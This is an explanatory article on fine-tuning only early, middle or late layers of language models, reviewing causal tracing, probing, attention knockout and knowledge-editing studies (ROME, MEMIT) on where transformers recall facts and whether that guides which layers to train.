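# Fine-tuning selected layers of a language model: where facts are recalled, and what early, middle and late adapters change

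## What does it mean to fine-tune only some layers of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of text, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training that adjusts the weights for a narrower purpose, such as a new task, a style of answering, or a set of facts missing from the original training text.

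A language model's weights are arranged in a stack of layers that share the same structure and process the text in order. Fine-tuning normally changes every layer, but a developer can keep most layers fixed and train only the early, middle or late ones. Several research groups have studied whether that choice affects what the model learns.

### One sentence through the stack

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained language models on invented facts, such as that the capital of a country named Norvessa is Lumo. Suppose a model that has learned this fact receives the words "The capital of Norvessa is". The model is a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for text generators, in which each position in the text can use information from itself and earlier positions but not later ones. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues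 (2024) describe the parts of this design in detail in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The sizes below are for Meta's Llama 3 8B and come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

A tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. A common word like "capital" is usually one token, while an invented name probably takes several. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers. From then on, each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it, and the stream itself does no processing.

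Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each makes two additions to the vector at every position. The first comes from attention, which computes how much weight to give each earlier position and adds information from those positions according to their weights. Only attention moves information between positions, so whatever the model has worked out at "Norvessa" must pass through it to reach the word "is". The second addition comes from the MLP, or feed-forward network, which treats each position separately. It expands the vector to 14,336 values, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result back to 4,096. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, one can view this as a memory lookup in which the first matrix detects patterns in the incoming vector and the second supplies something to add for each pattern detected. That view has led many researchers to look for stored facts in the MLPs.

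*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole update in one line:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention + Δ_MLP

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at one position after layer ℓ, and the two Δ terms are that layer's additions. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at "is" and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the model has learned the fact, the first token of "Lumo" should have the highest probability.

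Because the layers only add, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and the contributions of all 32 layers. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each layer added directly to the score for "Lumo". But what layer 20 adds depends on what layers 1 to 19 have already added, and a change at layer 5 alters the input of every later layer. Much of the difficulty in locating a fact comes from this dependence.

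### Frozen layers and adapters

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Fine-tuning only some layers freezes the others, which means their weights stay fixed while they still take part in the computation. Training only a few layers is an old practice. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) includes among its baselines an earlier experiment that trained only the last two layers of GPT-2.

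Their own method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes all the original weights and trains a small addition to selected weight matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is an original matrix with d rows and k columns, and it stays frozen. A is a trainable matrix with r rows and k columns that reduces the incoming vector to r numbers. B is a trainable matrix with d rows and r columns that expands those r numbers to d numbers. The rank r is usually far smaller than d or k, and the constant α sets the strength of the addition. W′ is the adapted model's effective matrix. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins. After training, one can permanently add the scaled product BA to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

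A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA pair of rank 8 for the same matrix has 65,536, or 1/256 as many. A pair of rank r can only produce a change of rank r or lower. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning needs only low-rank changes, and on their GPT-3 tasks a rank of one or two was enough. Researchers now commonly call such a pair an adapter, but Hu and colleagues used that word only for an older method that inserts extra modules between the existing ones.

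Fine-tuning only some layers with LoRA means attaching pairs only to the matrices in those layers. The position of the adapters changes the problem that training has to solve, and it isn't obvious whether that problem is easier with early or late adapters. If the adapters are only in the top eight of 32 layers, the first 24 layers process "The capital of Norvessa is" exactly as they did before fine-tuning, and the adapters have to produce "Lumo" from whatever is in the residual stream after those layers. Adapters in the bottom eight layers can alter the vector at "Norvessa" almost at once, but the 24 frozen layers above, which were trained without the adapters, must then turn the altered vector into the right answer.

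### Where "early" ends and "late" begins

The architecture has no borders between early, middle and late layers, so researchers choose them to suit their experiments. Ramnauth and Scassellati used three windows, each covering a quarter of the depth rather than a third, to keep them distinct. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, each window therefore holds eight layers, and the remaining eight belong to none. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, divided the same model into its first 16 and last 16 layers, with no middle. The two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether early or late adapters store new facts better. They also used different tasks, so the windows may be only part of the reason.

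The labels vary further in other papers. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports experiments on a 48-layer model in which layers 5–20 are early, 17–32 middle and 25–40 late. These ranges overlap, so layer 18 is both early and middle, and layer 30 is both middle and late. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides the layers into five equal segments and uses a five-digit code to record the choice of segment, with 00001 for the top fifth. It describes segment 01000 as "upper-middle", though by that code it is the second fifth from the bottom.

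Some studies define only one window. In *Beyond Temperature* (2026), "late-stage" adapters are in the last five layers, which are layers 18 to 22 in the small model TinyLlama. *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that feeds learned vectors into the model at a chosen layer L and places adapters in every layer from L upward. A finding about "middle layers" therefore means little without the layer numbers and the total depth. It also matters which matrices are adapted. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention weights, while the overlapping windows in the 48-layer model had adapters on one MLP matrix per layer.

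### Reasons to choose a site

One reason to fine-tune only some layers is to save computing resources. During training, the error signal travels from the output down to the lowest layer that has an adapter, so adapters confined to the top quarter of the layers avoid most of this computation, while adapters confined to the bottom quarter avoid almost none. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes by using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, so their figure doesn't measure the savings from adapting fewer layers. Adapting fewer layers reduces the number of stored parameters only modestly, because adapters are already small.

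A stronger reason to train only some layers is to limit what else changes in the model. Someone who adds a fact about Norvessa wants the model to answer "Lumo" when the question calls for it and "no" to "Is Norvessa's capital Merin?", while keeping its other abilities as they were. Training fewer layers might help because it leaves more of the network untouched, but a small change in a bad place can still do damage. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested whether models withheld a new fact where it did not apply, but did not test performance on unrelated benchmarks. They leave open whether training only some layers reduces side effects or only moves them.

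Researchers also use adapter placement as evidence about how models work. Ramnauth and Scassellati warn against inferring that facts are stored in the late layers just because late adapters learn them well and early ones learn them badly. Their results show that an adapter's position changes how the trained model behaves, which could happen even if a fact isn't stored in any one place in the network.

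### Reading out, changing and training

A statement such as "the fact is in layer 20" can express any of three claims, and researchers test each of them differently.

Saying that a model recalls a fact at layer 20 may mean that the answer can be read out there. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the layer's vectors to predict some property, such as which city is the capital. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, a limitation that *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) restates from earlier work. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives an example from a toy transformer, where probes fitted by ordinary least squares recovered the target quantity, but intervening on the directions they found did not have the matching effect.

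It may mean that changing layer 20 changes the answer. To test this, a researcher replaces the layer's internal state with one from another run, or alters its weights, and checks whether the model still answers "Lumo". This causal claim can be false even when the probe succeeds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the objects' vectors, but replacing those vectors had little effect on the output. Replacing the vectors at the same positions in the middle layers did change the output, although a probe could read the count there only weakly.

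Or it may mean that training layer 20 is an effective way to teach the model the answer. Testing this requires training layer 20 and other layers separately, then comparing how well the model learns the new fact in each case.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known example of how the layers where a model recalls a fact are not necessarily the best ones to change. For 652 facts that the model GPT-J completed correctly, they located each fact by causal tracing, which scrambles the subject's name and then restores internal states to see which ones bring back the right answer. They then used an editing method, ROME, to rewrite one MLP matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer, and repeated this at nine different layers. Edits did not work better at layers with a strong tracing effect. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7%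 of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised this only to 94.8%.

That figure is probably so lopsided partly because the edits were easy. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible rise in the false answer's probability at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But if an edit can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, a successful edit at layer 6 is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues also found near-zero correlations with other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of a layer, so the result isn't specific to ROME.

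### Factual recall and truthfulness

Factual recall is also different from truthfulness. Recall is the ability to produce the object of a fact from its subject and relation, such as "Lumo" from "Norvessa" and "capital". Truthfulness is the tendency to give true answers rather than common falsehoods. A model might complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", which shows it can recall the fact, but still answer "Sydney" to a question that prompts the common mistake. Another model might recall few facts but still be truthful if it says when it doesn't have the answer.

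Information that a probe can read from a model's internal vectors may have little effect on the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and telling it to judge them incorrectly as true or false. The model was right 40% of the time, which reflects how far it followed the instruction rather than what it knew. The researchers then examined a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the model's internal vectors at layer 20. They broke the vectors down into thousands of component features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% of the model's answers, while removing equally small groups that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped up to 27%. Removing random features flipped 1%.

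Even the effective removals did not make the model more honest. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only four changed from "false" to "true", and accuracy did not rise. The features influenced which answer the model gave, but not toward the correct one. The experiment covers one layer of one model, with only two possible answers, but it illustrates why a higher truthfulness score after training selected layers is hard to interpret. The model may have gained facts, become readier to state facts it already had, or shifted toward one kind of answer. Telling these apart requires testing both recall and truthfulness on the same model before and after training.

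## At which depths does a trained model recall a fact?

Most experiments suggest that a model recalls facts from its original training in two steps. In roughly the lower half of the layers, MLPs at the last token of the subject's name add information about the subject. In the upper half, attention moves the relevant part of that information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Researchers developed this account between 2020 and 2023, mainly on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by current standards. Later tests on Llama and Qwen models mostly support it, but their findings differ on the role of attention in the first few layers, and the results look more precise than the methods justify.

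### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

The best-known evidence comes from causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran the same prompt through a model three times. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the right answer is "Seattle", the steps are:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the residual-stream vector at every token and layer.
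2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they replace the vector with the saved clean one. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The indirect effect of the restored vector is the amount of probability it brings back:

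indirect effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

The total effect is the drop that the noise caused, P_clean − P_corrupted. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of the vectors that matter most.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject raised it by 8.7 percentage points at the best layer, layer 15. (An appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, a gain of only about 6.5 points.) Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 15 is the sixteenth, a third of the way up. Restoring a vector also helped in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which they expected because the model makes its prediction from there.

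To separate the effect of the MLPs from that of attention, they restored the outputs of only one kind of module. Restoring a single module's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The best MLP window was centred on layer 17 and covered layers 13 to 22. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, and its best window was centred on layer 32.

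A further test froze the MLP outputs at the subject token in their corrupted state, so that a restored vector could no longer change them. Vectors restored in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those restored in higher layers kept most of it. This suggests that a clean vector in a low layer helps only if the MLPs above it can process it, and that by the higher layers the MLPs have already made their contribution.

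From these results Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP receives a vector identifying the subject and adds properties that the model has memorized about it. These additions accumulate from layer to layer, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well, so layer 15 has no special status even in the original hypothesis.

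The best layer probably also varies between facts, which the averages don't show. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer for each fact separately, restoring one vector at the last subject token raised the answer's probability to 19.5% on average, well above what any fixed layer achieved, though some of that gain comes from picking the maximum of noisy measurements. The best token varies too. For "Windows Media Player", the word that mattered for recalling the manufacturer was "Windows", not "Player".

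### MLPs as memories

The view of an MLP as a memory lookup was already two years old. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noted that one can write an MLP, leaving out constant terms, as

MLP(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here f is the non-linear function, and K and V are the MLP's two matrices. Each row of K is a key that detects one pattern in the incoming vector x, and the corresponding row of V is the value that the MLP adds in proportion to how strongly x matches that pattern.

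"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" sampled 160 keys from the feed-forward layers of a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In layers 1–9 the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10–16 they were more often about meaning, such as passages about television shows. The values in the upper layers also tended to favour words that would plausibly come next, while values in the lower layers hardly ever did.

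The memory view describes a blend of many partial matches, and none of this shows that one key stores one fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the whole MLP's top word was not the top word of any single value. The memory view is still in use, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

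Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to find individual facts in this memory. They used BERT, an older 12-layer model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. A neuron here is one of the 3,072 intermediate values in an MLP, so it corresponds to one key. They scored each neuron by raising its activation gradually from zero to its normal value w and adding up the effect on the probability P of the right answer:

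score = w · ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the neuron's activation, and α runs from 0 to 1. A high score means the neuron contributes strongly to the answer. For each fact, the neurons kept were those that scored highly on most of about nine differently worded prompts.

This left an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling the activations raised it by 31%. The number of neurons is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average for each relation was between two and five.

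The top-layer result in BERT and the middle-layer result in GPT-2 XL come from different token positions, so they need not conflict. Dai and colleagues scored neurons at the blank, where BERT produces the answer. GPT-2 XL produces its answer at the end of the prompt, and Meng and colleagues also found strong effects in the top layers there. They found the middle-layer effects at the subject.

A more serious problem is that the same search also finds neurons for grammar. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found one BERT neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the fact neurons. Suppressing them shifted the probabilities but changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. The search therefore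 seems to find neurons that influence the next word, whether or not that word expresses a fact. Niu and colleagues also repeated causal tracing and found that the separation between an early MLP site and a late attention site disappeared for grammar and for many individual facts, which is a good reason not to draw conclusions from the trace of a single fact.

### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

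Causal tracing identifies vectors that can restore an answer, but it doesn't follow information from one token to another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tracked that movement in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using a method they called attention knockout. They set the attention score between two positions to minus infinity before the model converts scores into weights. This makes the weight zero, so the later position gets no information directly from the earlier one in that layer. If the answer's probability then falls, the model was using information that passed through the blocked connection.

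Researchers blocked the last position from attending to the subject, over nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. Doing this in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, and the critical layers were lower than those for the subject. From these results and tests on the vectors themselves, the researchers described recall as a three-step process.

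As the last token of the subject passes through the lower layers, its vector accumulates many associations, a process called **subject enrichment**. Geva and colleagues multiplied this vector by the unembedding matrix at each layer and took the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of the 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

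In **relation propagation**, information about which attribute is requested, such as an owner or a sport, reaches the last position before the critical information about the subject does.

**Attribute extraction.** Attention in the upper layers then brings the requested attribute to the last position. For 68% of the prompts, the model's final answer ranked first in the update that attention added in at least one layer, compared with 31% for MLP updates. The answer's average rank in the subject vector was about 1,000, so attention was not just copying that vector's top-ranked word.

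The third step differs from Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, in which attention only copies. In 30% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention) whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these heads were mostly in layers 24–45. Some of the knowledge may therefore be in the attention weights of the upper half of the model, where an experiment restricted to early MLPs would miss it.

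Geva and colleagues acknowledge that knocking out the path from the subject to the last position has little effect if the information has already leaked to a word in between. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) gives some evidence of such leakage. When its experiments stopped earlier relation words from attending to the subject, the rank of the correct answer changed in the part of the attention output that came from the relation words. Blocking several layers at once reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so knockout is better at showing that a path matters than at showing that it doesn't.

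### Readable before the model can say it

Layerwise probing fits a separate linear probe at each depth to see where a property becomes readable. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) did this with Llama models, using 50 chemical elements. They put each element into 11 prompt templates, such as "The atomic number of Mg is", and recorded the vector at the last token. By the intermediate layers, linear regressions on these vectors predicted properties such as atomic number well.

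Lei and Cooper also applied Llama-3-8B's own output step to the vector at each layer, to see which token the model would produce if it ended there. Number tokens such as "12", the atomic number of magnesium, entered the top 50 only in much later layers. Lei and Cooper concluded that intermediate layers encode the fact and later layers put it into words. That may be right, but the two measurements aren't equally sensitive, because they trained a new regression for every layer, while the model's output step was trained only on vectors from the last layer. A number could be present in the middle layers in a form that the output step can't use.

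Here too, the model may not use the information a probe can read. When a prompt asked for an element's atomic number, a probe could predict the element's group (its column in the periodic table) from the intermediate layers about as well as when the prompt asked for the group. The model doesn't need to output the group to complete "The atomic number of Mg is", so the probe may have picked up a general representation of magnesium that carries many of its properties. In the later layers, the group became harder to read from these prompts, but the answer was still there.

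Lei and Cooper also replaced the last token's vector at layer 20 of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with one calculated from other elements' vectors and the target element's place in the periodic table. With the two best geometric layouts, more than 70% of the atomic numbers the model then produced were within two of the target. Layouts with shuffled positions did poorly. The model can therefore use numerical information supplied a quarter of the way up, but it may normally retrieve the number at a different layer.

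### Do newer models use the same depth?

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, testing each model on 100 facts it recalled correctly. In the GPT and Llama models, the largest effects at the last subject token mostly came from early MLPs, as in the older work. In the Qwen models, early attention also had large effects, concentrated in the fourth layer of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B.

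A second test gave a different picture. Choe and colleagues restored the clean vector but forced one module to keep its corrupted output, choosing the layers where that module's effect was most concentrated. If the module matters, the benefit of restoration should shrink. They found these reductions:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
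| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, MLPs matter most in every family, and attention matters least in the two models where restoring it had seemed so effective. Choe and colleagues explain this by saying that information blocked in one layer's attention can pass through another's. They then intervened more strongly by setting a module's output at the subject token to zero for five layers. In Qwen this made early attention look important again, and they concluded that Qwen stores many facts there.

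The evidence doesn't prove that early attention stores facts. A subject's name is often several tokens long, and attention has to combine them at the last one before an MLP can recognize the whole name, so removing early attention would prevent recall even if attention stored nothing. Meng and colleagues had seen stronger early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL, and suggested that models with fewer layers might have to gather the name in just one or two of them. But the number of layers can't be the full explanation, because Choe and colleagues saw no clear attention effect in the restoration tests on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium or Llama-3.2-3B, which have at most 28 layers.

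A model's family does not reliably predict where it recalls facts either. GPT-2 Large showed a strong contribution from early attention, unlike most GPT models. When Choe and colleagues zeroed modules in Llama models, Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention, while Llama-3.1-8B depended on early MLPs. DeepSeek's distilled models, which are Llama or Qwen models further trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, mostly kept the restoration pattern of the model they started from. This suggests that substantial further training does not necessarily move the site of recall.

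*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026), a replication, found more agreement. It traced Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. A masked diffusion model fills in a row of blanks over several steps, and each position can use information from both sides. In all four models, the main early site was the MLPs in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token. Qwen and Dream also had a weaker contribution from early attention. Dream was initialized with Qwen's weights, so it may have inherited this. LLaDA was trained from scratch with a different objective and still had the same MLP site, which is good evidence that the site is not specific to GPT-style training.

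A model that gives the right answer a probability of 90% can lose and recover more probability than one that gives it 30%. To compare models, Park and Jo therefore expressed each effect as a share of the drop that the noise caused, and sorted facts by the model's confidence. The peak recovery ranged from 65% to 86% in Llama and from 69% to 77% in Qwen, depending on confidence, but its location stayed the same. The diffusion models had weaker peaks even for equally confident answers, at 17–31% in LLaDA and 34–53% in Dream, so recall seems more spread out in them.

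"Early-to-middle" is still a wide range, and the exact peak differs between models. *The Quantum Sieve Tracer* (2026) reports a peak at layer 9 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B but layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, roughly half and a quarter of the way up. The paper's description equates the steepest rise in the trace with the peak, so these figures deserve less weight than the larger comparisons. Even so, they are a reason not to apply a layer number, or even a percentage of depth, from one model to another. The stage at which attention moves information to the last position may be more stable across languages. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) used attention knockout on factual prompts in English and other languages, and found that the critical layers for subject and relation were 10–20 in both cases.

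### What a peak in a trace can hide

A large effect at layer 15 may come partly from earlier layers, because the restored vector replaces the whole residual stream at that token and so contains everything added up to that point. Restoring a vector very early may have little effect, since it may not yet contain the full name and the next few layers will mix in corrupted information from the subject's other tokens. The effect may also be small in very late layers, because attention has already carried the corrupted information to the end of the prompt. This alone could produce a peak somewhere in between, even if many layers contributed equally. Restoring module outputs or freezing the MLPs, as Meng and colleagues did, helps to separate a layer's own contribution from what earlier layers added.

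The type of corruption strongly affects the result. Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the normal spread of the token vectors, and found that much weaker noise barely disturbed the answer, which left little to restore. But strong noise produces inputs unlike those in the model's training data. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear MLP peak around layer 16, which was no longer prominent with replacement. Across window sizes, the peaks were two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

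Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the noise results are false, and replacement gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks. The results may differ partly because the two methods remove different information. Swapping in another famous landmark changes only the subject's identity, while noise can also destroy the information that the subject is a famous landmark. Restoring a clean vector after adding noise may therefore bring back the general kind of subject as well as the particular fact.

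How researchers score the answer also affects where recall appears to happen. Zhang and Nanda compared the probability of the right answer with the logit difference, which is the right answer's score before the softmax minus a wrong answer's. When they replaced the subject, the summed effect at the last subject token was 4.3 times that at the middle subject tokens using probability, but only 1.2 times using the logit difference. They recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the logit difference to trace models in which each layer has several alternative MLPs and activates only some of them for each token.

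Restoring several layers together, as most of these studies do, makes the peak look sharper. Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs in GPT-2 XL one at a time and in windows of three, five and ten layers. Restoring single layers gave a weak peak. The peaks from windows were 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The layers in a window may do something together that none of them does alone, or the window may keep corrupted information out for longer. Either way, the result is evidence about the whole window rather than the layer at its centre.

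Single-layer tests have the opposite problem if neighbouring layers do similar work. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer of Pythia-410m, a small open model, turned the residual-stream vector. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers each turned it by a similar, much smaller angle. The middle layers of deeper Pythia models made even smaller changes. Liu and colleagues concluded that most layers behave like an ensemble, in which many similar contributions average out one another's errors.

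They used ordinary web text and did not test factual recall, but their result fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLPs are largely interchangeable. It would also explain why restoring one MLP output had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL while restoring ten had a large one. If neighbouring layers can compensate for the loss of a middle layer, a model may still answer correctly after a researcher disables that layer, even if the layer normally contributes to the answer.

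## Does knowing where a fact is recalled tell us which layer to train?

Where a fact is recalled is only a rough guide to which layer to train. Causal tracing can identify a region of a model where edits tend to work, but it predicts poorly which layer is best for a particular fact, and edits also succeed at many layers where tracing finds little effect. Most of the evidence comes from knowledge editing, in which researchers alter a few weights to change a model's answer to one question. This is a narrower task than training adapters on many examples, though some of the experiments also fine-tuned one or several layers in the ordinary way.

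### How ROME and MEMIT use the trace

Meng and colleagues followed their tracing experiments with a natural test. If the middle MLPs store facts, then rewriting one of them should change a fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats an MLP's second matrix W as a memory that turns a key k (the MLP's intermediate values) into an output Wk. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, it works as follows:

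1. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the MLP's intermediate values at the last token of the name. This gives the key k*.
2. It uses gradient descent to find an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's normal output at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original.
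3. It changes W so that k* now produces v*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that summarizes which keys the layer usually receives. The change is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, like the update from the smallest possible LoRA pair.

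Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from their CounterFact dataset. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases on the original prompt and 96.4% on rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer also reached 100% on the original prompt, but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

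They then tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits carried over to rephrased prompts best when made at the last subject token, peaking at the 18th layer, close to where tracing had shown the strongest MLP effects. They concluded that they had correctly identified where and how the model stores facts.

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. They traced GPT-J and, instead of picking one layer, chose all the MLPs that seemed to matter at the subject, which were layers 3–8. MEMIT first finds the vector z that the residual stream should contain after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then works upward from layer 3, changing each MLP ℓ so that it adds

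(z − h) / (8 − ℓ + 1)

where h is the current vector after layer 8. Layer 3 therefore covers a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 the rest. MEMIT recalculates h after each step.

After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the model rated the new answer as more probable than the old one on 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of the rephrased ones. ROME, applied 10,000 times in succession, achieved about 50% on both. So spreading the change over several layers probably helps when there are many edits. But we can't conclude from these scores that the facts were stored in layers 3–8, which MEMIT edited, because editing other layers might have worked as well.

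### Testing the link one fact at a time

In the GPT-J experiment described earlier, Hase and colleagues found that many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that MEMIT edits (4–9 in their numbering, which starts at 1), for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If location mattered, editing those facts at layer 6 should have worked less well.

They scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved:

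rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that came back when five neighbouring MLP outputs were restored together, measured at the token where the effect was largest. At layer 6, its correlation with the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse when the tracing effect was stronger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

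Their regression had the form

score = β_ℓ + γ_ℓ × tracing effect + error

Here β_ℓ is a baseline for layer ℓ. Used alone, it predicts the same score for every fact edited at that layer. The second term tests whether a fact's own trace improves the prediction.

ROME's goal differs from that of tracing, which starts from a damaged input and recovers the true answer. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with five editing problems:

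- **Error Injection** makes the model give a chosen false answer, as before.
- **Tracing Reversal** makes it give whatever answer it produces when noise scrambles the subject.
- **Fact Erasure** lowers the probability of the true answer.
- **Fact Amplification** raises that probability.
- **Fact Forcing** also raises it, but while noise scrambles the subject.

They tried each with ROME, with MEMIT over five layers, and with fine-tuning of one layer or five adjacent layers. The fine-tuning used ordinary gradient descent with a limit on how far any weight could move. In the table below, the main figure is the percentage of variation in the rewrite score explained by the choice of layer. The figure in brackets is how many percentage points tracing adds.

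| Editing problem | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Error Injection | 75.6 (+0.2) | 77.5 (+0.2) | 94.7 (+0.1) | 67.7 (+0.1) |
| Tracing Reversal | 6.7 (+0.0) | 75.1 (+0.1) | 29.4 (+1.5) | 21.2 (+0.6) |
| Fact Erasure | 64.3 (+0.3) | 69.8 (+0.2) | 85.7 (+0.0) | 92.5 (+0.0) |
| Fact Amplification | 38.3 (+1.0) | 42.4 (+1.1) | 88.0 (+0.0) | 90.5 (+0.1) |
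| Fact Forcing | 69.7 (+2.7) | 63.4 (+3.2) | 42.2 (+0.3) | 34.5 (+0.9) |

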